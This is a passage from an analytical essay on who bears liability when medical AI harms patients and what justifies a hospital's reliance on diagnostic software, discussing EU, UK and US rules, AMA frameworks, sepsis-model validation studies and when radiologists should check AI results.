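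Once the duties apply, they could help the widow indirectly. She might learn from the logs what score the software gave the man's scan, and under the new directive a court can presume that a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. It is less clear that the duties would improve supervision, because a hospital could appoint a competent, trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the software and still give her too little time to examine the scans.

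Few governments have written rules specifically about AI errors. Only four countries in the World Health Organization's European region reported having liability standards for such errors in a November 2025 WHO survey cited by Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*.

In the United Kingdom, doctors' representatives want to use product law in much the same way as the EU. Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026) reports that the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, warns that current law can make doctors fully liable for mistakes that originate in software. Its examples include a system that misses a lung tumour on an X-ray and one that wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The society asks the government to classify AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers bear part of the liability. NHS Resolution,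 which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

In the warfarin example, a doctor who prescribed a plainly dangerous dose without checking it could still be negligent, even if the developer were liable for the defective recommendation. The proposal to classify AI as a product would give the patient another party to sue, but it would not release the doctor from liability.

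### Who is liable in American states

The United States has no national rule on liability for medical AI. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) summarises the general position: malpractice law holds the doctor responsible for negligence even when AI was involved, hospitals may share the risk depending on the facts, and vendors' liability is limited and varies. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, thinks courts know how to deal with doctors and hospitals but have almost no precedent for holding AI accountable (Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026)). Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, however, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Hilbert was talking about AI in general, so he and Anderson may both be right. In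 medical cases, developers have so far had an unusually good defence, because a doctor nearly always made the final decision.

State legislatures have mostly tried to keep humans involved in health care decisions. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites a count of 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed in 2026. Eight states limited health insurers' ability to refuse coverage on the basis of AI alone, and at least five restricted AI in mental health care. California will require hospitals and clinics to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI tools. In *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, the lawyers Pitts and Hennessy (2026) interpret the state's new laws to mean that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will be responsible for how AI behaves in patient care.

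California's approach seems better targeted than a rule addressed to the radiologist, because the hospital controls her working conditions. Its effect will depend on what counts as independent judgement. Hospitals will have little to change if an override button is enough, but many will have to start recording how often clinicians catch the software's errors if regulators ask for that information.

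New York lawmakers have considered a harsher approach. The Los Angeles Times essay describes a bill that would treat clinical AI like a person practising medicine without a licence, which could make even basic medical guidance from AI illegal. The essay's writer, an emergency doctor who has joined an AI company, has an interest in defeating such bills, but is right that under them many patients would get no advice at all instead of a doctor's.

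### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. It assigns distinct duties to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The association argues that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control (Healthcare Dive's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026)).

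The framework is based on the principle that liability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. Economists and lawyers have long defended similar principles, because making that party pay encourages it to take precautions. In the brain-scan case, the principle divides responsibility quite sensibly. Only the developer could have changed the training data. The hospital could have tested the software locally or sent borderline scans to a radiologist, and only the emergency doctor could have noticed that the man seemed too ill to go home. The principle works less well when two parties could each have prevented the death, because each will say the other could have done so more easily.

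On 9 November the association's House of Delegates resolved to seek laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and that make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim adds that the association wants protection for doctors who use AI products as intended, compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, and disclosure of products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for any harmful errors that result. An earlier policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, assigned liability to whoever mandates AI and, for misdiagnoses by autonomous systems, to the systems' developers.

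There is a fairly good case for protecting doctors who reject AI advice. The mock juries punished radiologists for disagreeing with correct software, and a doctor who is afraid to disagree can't supervise the software well. The argument for protecting doctors who follow the advice is that they often cannot check it. Bettelheim gives the association's example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to verify.

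Together, though, the two protections could leave some patients without compensation. Suppose the software flags a bleed and the radiologist dismisses the flag. The software was right, so it was not defective, and a broad law would protect the radiologist. Or suppose the software misses a bleed, as it is known to do in 5% of cases, and the radiologist agrees with it. The software may again not be defective, and she used it as intended. In both cases the patient could have no one to claim from unless the hospital was at fault. Legislators could avoid this by protecting doctors only from the argument that disagreeing with AI, or agreeing with it, is careless in itself. A radiologist who barely looked at the scan would then remain liable whether she agreed with the software or not.

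The American Medical Association's proposals would move liability away from doctors. State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, have tended to push the other way. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the association, objecting that principles issued by the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the doctor solely liable. Glenn Cohen of Harvard was surprised by how much the principles emphasised doctors, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. The association and the federation have since held a joint forum on accountability, and published its proceedings on 12 November 2026. The federation is drafting recommendations for systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision. KFF notes that the recommendations will not be binding, though boards and legislators could use them.

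Hospitals and the leading AI laboratories are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and answer for them, according to Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Hospitals worry about using them where mistakes are dangerous, and also fear that an agent could act outside the hospital's protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson says the health system is currently responsible if that happens.

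Much of this dispute takes place in contract negotiations. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises health care providers to use the buyer's market to bargain for indemnification (a promise by the vendor to cover their legal losses), adequate insurance for the developer, help with monitoring the tool, and the removal of disclaimers. Vendors may resist broad indemnities, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. A large hospital chain may get these terms, but a rural clinic probably will not, so relying on contracts will tend to put the risk on those least able to reduce it.

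Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Hospitals want developers to do more of the monitoring, because hospitals find it hard to detect flaws in opaque systems. But each needs the other's data to monitor them, because patients return to the hospital with bleeds that the software missed, and only the developer can compare results from many hospitals.

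Doctors have less influence on these negotiations than they would like. In its 2026 survey, the American Medical Association found that 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI. This strengthens the argument for making hospitals liable when they impose a tool, since a doctor who had no say in choosing it cannot reasonably be held responsible for that choice.

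### Makers that accept liability

Some companies already accept part of the risk. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability and that Doctronic's insurance might be a sign that more technology companies will accept it.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system since renamed LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a specialist interpreting them. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the system's performance when clinics use it as directed. A family doctor who uses the system usually cannot read retinal photographs herself, so it would make little sense to hold her responsible for the system's reading.

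Without insurance, a few large judgments could bankrupt a small company and leave injured patients uncompensated. Insurers may also demand evidence before they set a price, so a developer that has measured its error rates carefully could pay less. However, a bad software update can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals in the same week, and all of their claims would go to the same insurer. Insurers of doctors face less of this risk.

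How much developers should pay also depends on the rule for doctors. In an earlier example, the software missed 10 bleeds and a radiologist would have missed 20. Suppose one missed bleed in five leads to a death and compensation is $1 million per death. If the developer must pay for both deaths the software causes, it owes $2 million. The radiologist would cause four deaths, but if only one resulted from carelessness and the law requires payment only for careless mistakes, she or her employer owes $1 million. A hospital that looked only at legal costs would choose the radiologist, even though two more patients would die.

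Making the developer pay only for defects would remove that distortion but might leave both families with nothing. The better solution is to apply the same rule to both readers. If someone had to compensate every family regardless of fault, the software would cost $2 million and the radiologist $4 million, and the cheaper choice would also be the safer one. New Zealand already compensates people for injuries from medical treatment without requiring them to prove negligence, and the United States compensates people injured by vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. Such schemes are expensive if they cover many injuries, and someone still has to decide whether a missed bleed or the original illness caused a death.

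### Legal personhood

The law could also make the AI system itself liable by treating it as a legal person, as it treats companies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic persons" as a legal status for the most sophisticated robots. Many experts objected, and the European Commission did not take up the idea. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, so Doctronic's software cannot hold malpractice insurance there, though the company can.

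Making the software a legal person would do little for the widow. A company can pay damages because it has assets, but software would have only the assets someone gave it. Its owner could provide very little and let the software take the blame, protecting the people behind it. The law could require the owner to provide enough money or insurance to cover every claim, but it could do that without making the software a person. Medical licences raise a similar issue. The American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains the association's policy that AI cannot hold one. Losing a licence ends a doctor's career, but software has no career to lose, and a regulator can already withdraw a product from sale.

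### What a payment leaves out

Legal liability can make up for much of what is missing when a machine can't bear responsibility. It can provide compensation to the family of a patient who dies, and well-designed rules can give the developer and the hospital a reason to prevent further deaths. This weakens the argument that AI can't be trusted with decisions because it has nothing to lose, since the people who build and use it can have a lot to lose.

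But a party can be liable for an outcome without having thought about the patient at all. An insurer that pays for the man's death has not judged whether he was safe to send home. Parsons and Rodman would still say that nobody took responsibility for the reading of his scan, and Susienka would say that money cannot replace a person who takes moral responsibility for a treatment decision. If they are right that patients are owed a person who takes this responsibility, the law must require a person to make certain decisions, because assigning liability alone would not provide one.

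Liability can also make it harder for the widow to get an explanation. A hospital that expects a lawsuit has a reason to say as little as possible, and it may offer her a settlement if she keeps the details secret. Many American states bar lawyers from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence, but fewer protect an admission of fault. In New Zealand, one public body compensates injured patients, while a separate, independent commissioner investigates complaints about their care and can publish what went wrong. A secret settlement might satisfy the widow, but other hospitals using the same software would not learn that they should check the scans it cleared.

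## What justified reliance on a diagnostic system requires

A hospital has to decide whether to rely on scan-reading software before there have been any deaths or lawsuits. It can check most of what would justify that reliance, even if philosophers never agree on whether it counts as trust. The hospital can find out how accurate the software is on its own patients, whether the software declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, and which results a person should check. It can also make sure staff would notice if the software got worse, and settle who must explain a failure, compensate those harmed and correct the problem.

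### Reliance before trust

Kerasidou and colleagues warn that efforts to win public trust in medical AI can leave people vulnerable. They would start instead with reliance that people can enforce, backed by laws and regulators strong enough to fix problems and correct imbalances of power. Trust might develop later, if people were treated decently for years.

On this view, the man with the headache needed a regulator that could withdraw a bad product and a court that could make someone pay damages, whatever he believed about the developer. He would still have to trust the regulator and the court, but this is an improvement because a regulator can demand test results that a patient could neither obtain nor interpret.

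The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust* that people should aim for well-placed trust, which means trusting those who are competent, honest and reliable and refusing to trust the rest. She thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust, because some people, such as the fraudster Bernard Madoff, do not deserve it. Anyone who wants to be trusted can help by providing evidence that others can judge. If the same software catches 95% of bleeds at one hospital and 80% at another, a leaflet that made patients at both equally confident would mislead those at the second.

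Patients seem to want this kind of evidence. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 18 patients, 14 doctors and six nurse coordinators about a planned program that would predict how long people survive with an implanted heart pump. Patients and doctors cared mostly about whether its predictions were accurate and whether researchers had tested it on relevant patients. Some doctors thought accuracy of about 70% would be enough, while others wanted 90% or more. An endorsement from their medical team made patients more willing to trust the program, but they still wanted to judge for themselves. The sample was small, and all but one of the patients already had a pump, so people still facing the decision might answer differently.

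### Accuracy on the hospital's own patients

In the invented hospital, the software misses 10 of 200 bleeds. If its sensitivity fell from 95% to 80% at another hospital with the same mix of patients, it would miss 40. The false omission rate would rise from 1 in 883 to about 1 in 222, but the emergency doctor would see the same "no bleed" on her screen.

Epic Systems, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the condition higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan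 and found an AUROC of only 0.63. At their alert threshold, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic had not necessarily made a mistake in its own analysis, but objected that it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little use to patients. The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting cases doctors already suspect, without giving them an early warning. A local test therefore has to use the right definition of the disease and count only warnings that come early enough to help.

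Later studies confirmed the weak performance and found that it varied widely. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of the first model in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and calculated an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which means it was least accurate where staff most needed a good warning.

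In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and higher than the old version's at every site. But the score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those cut-offs, a patient who scored 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The model was already sending alerts during the study, and these may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that counted towards a diagnosis of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not change after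 the model was introduced, so the effect was probably small.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that most of the studies in the meta-analysis concerned first-generation models and that Epic advises customers to validate tools locally. Both points are fair, but in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second. Wong and colleagues add in their 2026 study that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, the interviewee Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" because a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

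A hospital can usually detect a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 80% by running 100 old scans with known bleeds through the software. It should expect about five misses at 95% and 20 at 80%, a difference that chance would rarely hide. Testing the next 1,000 patients is less informative, because only about 20 would have a bleed. At 80% sensitivity, the software would miss four of those on average, but about one time in 14 it would miss no more than one, which is the average at 95%. The hospital also needs scans from healthy patients to count false alarms, and enough scans from unusual groups, such as people who have had brain surgery, to see whether the software is less accurate for them.

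### Declining to answer

Even accurate software does better on some scans than others, so a doctor needs to know how likely a particular result is to be wrong. A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% chance of a bleed should have one. *Abstention* means giving no answer, ideally when the answer would probably be wrong.

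Besides being calibrated, a system's risk estimates must distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Ten of the 8,830 patients whom the software cleared had a bleed. A program that gave all 8,830 a risk of 0.11% would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but it wouldn't show which patients were more likely to have a bleed. Better software would report a much higher risk for the 500 patients in the earlier example whose scores were just under the cut-off. It could then abstain on them and pass their scans to a radiologist.

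A language model can say that it does not know or ask for more information. If it guesses instead, a doctor may be unable to tell the guess from a well-founded answer. But a model that refused every question would never guess and would be useless. A hospital should therefore test the model it plans to use on two sets of cases, one where the right response is to decline or ask for more information and one where the model has enough information to answer. It can count the guesses in the first set and the needless refusals in the second.

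Some medical software already abstains. The urgent care program that Zeltzer and colleagues studied made a recommendation only when it was confident enough. Epic's second sepsis model has a cruder rule. During a patient's first hour in hospital, its scores are too unreliable to use unless a blood count is available. Depending on the health system, 10% to 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand.

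Wong and colleagues left out patients without a score when they calculated the 2026 model's accuracy. That is reasonable for judging the scores the model does give, but a hospital also has to care for the patients without one. At Michigan the model could score about 70% of sepsis cases and caught 60% of those, so it gave warning of roughly 42% of all cases. A product can look more accurate if it gives no score for difficult patients. Its maker should therefore publish how often it gives no score alongside its accuracy, and the hospital must make sure staff do not read a missing score as a low one.

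### When a person should check

Some results are worth a radiologist's time and others may not be. A human reading of a cleared scan is worth its cost when

*f* × *c* × *H* > *C*

where *f* is the false omission rate, *c* is the share of the software's misses that the reader would catch, *H* is the harm of a missed bleed and *C* is the cost of the reading.

Suppose that one missed bleed in five leads to a death that treatment would have prevented, and that the hospital counts a death as a loss of $5 million, which is less than American regulators usually assume. A miss then does $1 million of harm on average. A radiologist takes about eight and a half minutes to read a scan, which costs $30 of her time. She also wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients, who each have an extra scan or night in hospital costing $2,000. This adds $20 per reading, for a total of $50. If she reads independently and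 catches 90% of the software's misses, the values are as follows.

| Scans she reads | Chance of a bleed | Readings per bleed found | Value of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cleared scans | 1 in 883 | 981 | $1,020 |
| Cleared, score just under the cut-off | 1 in 63 | 69 | $14,400 |
| Cleared, all other scores | 1 in 4,165 | 4,628 | $216 |
| All cleared scans, if sensitivity is 80% | 1 in 222 | 246 | $4,060 |
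| Scans at a clinic with no software and no radiologist | 1 in 50 | 56 | $18,000 |

On these figures, reading all the cleared scans is worth about 20 times what it costs, and even the scans the software clears most confidently are worth reading. The readings would cost more than they are worth only if the software missed fewer than 1 bleed in every 18,000 cleared scans. A hospital that can hire enough radiologists therefore cannot defend autonomous reading by citing the cost of checking.

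The hospital can defend letting the software clear scans that the radiologist hasn't read if there are too few radiologists, because she could use the time for other work. As the last row of the table shows, she would find at most two bleeds in the 8,330 confidently cleared scans, but about 150 if she spent the same time reading as many scans for the clinic. The hospital should then send her the 500 borderline scans, let the software clear the rest and lend her to the clinic.

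The result depends on the inputs, and some are hard to estimate. If she sees "no bleed" first and catches only 40% of the misses, each reading of a cleared scan is worth about $450. She may also miss the bleeds that the software confidently misses, so 90% is probably too high for the third row. The hospital chooses the value of a death, while the patient bears the risk. Counting missed bleeds in other patients instead of dollars avoids putting a price on life, but the hospital must still compare one group of patients with another.

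Wong and colleagues' 2026 study found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 sepsis alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. At five minutes an alert, that is about two to three hours of work per case. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, so the work may well be worthwhile. But nurses who get 20 or more false alarms for every real case may start to dismiss alerts without looking, and checking becomes less worthwhile as they catch fewer cases.

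Few hospitals can be using a rule like this today, because it requires knowing the software's false omission rate on their own patients, which takes local validation, and how often their own doctors catch its mistakes.

### Monitoring, incidents and updates

A good local test measures how one version of the software performs at one time, but hospitals buy new scanners, their patients change, and developers issue updates. Stanford Medicine (2025), describing a JAMA report on AI in medicine, notes that a program's code may have changed a dozen times before a conventional trial produces results. The report recommends trials built into ordinary care, quick comparisons between versions, and continuous monitoring.

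Monitoring a program that rarely makes mistakes is hard. Suppose a radiologist at the invented hospital reads a random 5% of the scans the program clears in a year, about 440 of the 10,000 it handles. Those scans would contain an average of half a missed bleed if sensitivity were still 95%, and two if it had fallen to 80%, so a year of checking could easily fail to detect the drop. The hospital would learn more by tracing every patient who returns with a bleed after a clear result, and more still if the developer combined such reports from all its customers.

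Updates are easier to control. The hospital can keep its 100 old scans with known bleeds and run them through each new version before doctors start using it. It should not give those scans to the developer, who might adjust the software to do well on them. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review recommends validating the software again after every material update or change in how staff work, and recording which version produced each result. Without such records, neither the hospital nor a court could work out what went wrong. In August 2025 the FDA finalised its guidance on plans that let makers change AI devices without a new submission. The FDA expects makers to set out the testing and monitoring in advance.

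The American government may soon rely more heavily on monitoring. On 13 November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the country's largest public health insurance programmes, published a roadmap for what the administration calls "clinical super intelligence". The National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) describes the roadmap's standard for AI as "better than today", and takes this to mean the agency may support early use despite some remaining risks. ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) reports that federal agencies also intend to collect more data on how products perform after they go on sale.

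"Better than today" is a sensible standard where care is poor or unavailable, but applying it requires knowing how good care is today, and hospitals seldom measure that. Early approval makes sense only if someone will withdraw a product that turns out to be worse than existing care. The roadmap is not binding, and the slow retirement of Epic's first sepsis model suggests that publishing bad results is not enough to make hospitals stop using a product.

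### A party that explains, compensates and corrects

Before a hospital uses diagnostic software on patients, it should know who will talk to the family if the software misses a bleed on a scan, who will pay compensation, and who can change the system or switch it off. These can be different parties. The developer's insurer might pay, for example, while the hospital explains what happened. But the family should have one place to go, and whoever speaks to them should have access to the scan, the software's score for it, and the version of the software used.

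*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) explains why software cannot take over this task, drawing on observations of breast screening and of meetings where teams plan cancer treatment. As part of their ordinary work, staff there show colleagues that what they do is competent and fits how the organisation works. An AI's explanation is only material for the account that a professional then has to give, and the trustworthiness at stake is the professional's.

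Procter and colleagues also distinguish a *formal* account, such as a written explanation that is the same for every reader, from a *situated* one, which the speaker fits to the listener and rephrases if they do not understand. A printout showing that the scan's score was below the cut-off is a formal account. The widow needs someone who can find out what she already knows, answer her next question and admit what the hospital did not check. A language model could do some of this, but it could not commit the hospital to changing anything.

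Proof of insurance, a record of who can suspend the software, and a written agreement that names these parties would be good evidence that a hospital has met this condition. Some makers, such as Digital Diagnostics, already accept responsibility for their products' results. In many other cases, hospitals, doctors and vendors are still arguing over liability, so a family may have to sue to find out who is responsible.

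In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill argued that targets and audits can distract professionals from their real work and make them answer to managers more than to the public. A hospital could likewise keep a complete file of validation reports for its diagnostic system and still have nobody who would call the family when a patient dies.

### The American Medical Association's framework for AI agents

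The American Medical Association published a framework on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in the National Law Review, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework sets out four questions: what function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can perform it and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the risks and outcomes.

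The framework covers most of what a hospital needs to check. Its questions about evidence include whether the AI suits the hospital's patients and how uncertain its results are. The evidence must be stronger where failure would do more harm. After introducing the AI, providers should keep reviewing the evidence and the AI's authority. Each party's accountability depends on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, so the hospital would bear much of the accountability in the brain-scan case.

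The framework is not binding, and it leaves the hardest decisions, including what an agent may do, to the providers who use it. A hospital that wanted to save money could give the software a great deal of authority on little evidence. Agreeing in advance on a false omission rate above which a radiologist must read the scan would make that harder, as would a rule that the software automatically loses its authority if it fails a test.

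Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, points out that an agent can complete several steps without supervision, so a bad decision could harm a patient before a doctor can step in. A radiologist can reread a scan while the patient waits, but nobody can take back a drug that an agent has ordered and a nurse has given, so an agent's decisions have to be checked before any step that staff cannot undo.

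The principle also allows more than the association's June 2026 policy, under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. If authority depends on performance, software that performs well enough could eventually be allowed to act alone. Abu Dhabi's health department is preparing for that possibility with a framework for "AI clinicians", published in October and described in Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026). The framework would require a separate assessment for each clinical activity and stronger evidence for a wider role, but it still requires physician oversight and accountability at every level.

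### What each side could accept

Defenders of reliability could accept a system that met all these conditions, since they ask for evidence that a system works and a reason to think it will keep working. Computational reliabilism, for instance, bases justified belief on a good record, and local validation and monitoring ensure that the record comes from the hospital and version in use. Having a named party also supports reliability, because people who will face consequences have more reason to run the tests and report bad results honestly, though defenders of computational reliabilism may see this condition as a separate matter of redress.

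Those who want the more accurate reader to decide, whether software or radiologist, will also ask for a comparison with doctors on the same patients. They can fairly object that hospitals rarely hold radiologists to these standards. A hospital that measures only the software's misses cannot tell whether the software or the radiologist should read the scan. They would welcome the rule for checking, because it keeps a radiologist only where she prevents more harm than she causes.

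People who think that only someone who can answer for a decision should make it will be harder to satisfy. Passing tests would not give software obligations, so Hatherley could call a system that passed every test reliable but not trustworthy. Parsons and Rodman want a clinician to have thought about the case, which a hospital executive who takes responsibility for the software has not done. In practice, though, this view and the rule for checking can lead to the same decision. On the invented figures, a hospital with enough radiologists should have one read every cleared scan under both. They differ when radiologists are scarce, or when software becomes so accurate that a reading almost never finds anything.

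These conditions do least to satisfy people who believe that patients are owed a human decision. In the brain-scan case, the emergency doctor can still meet that demand by judging for herself whether to send the man home. But suppose the software recommending comfort care for the unconscious 84-year-old were accurate, calibrated, closely monitored and fully insured. Susienka would still say that the hospital had wronged the patient if no surgeon had considered whether to operate. The hospital would have to require a surgeon's judgement separately, and the software's record would not justify dropping that requirement.
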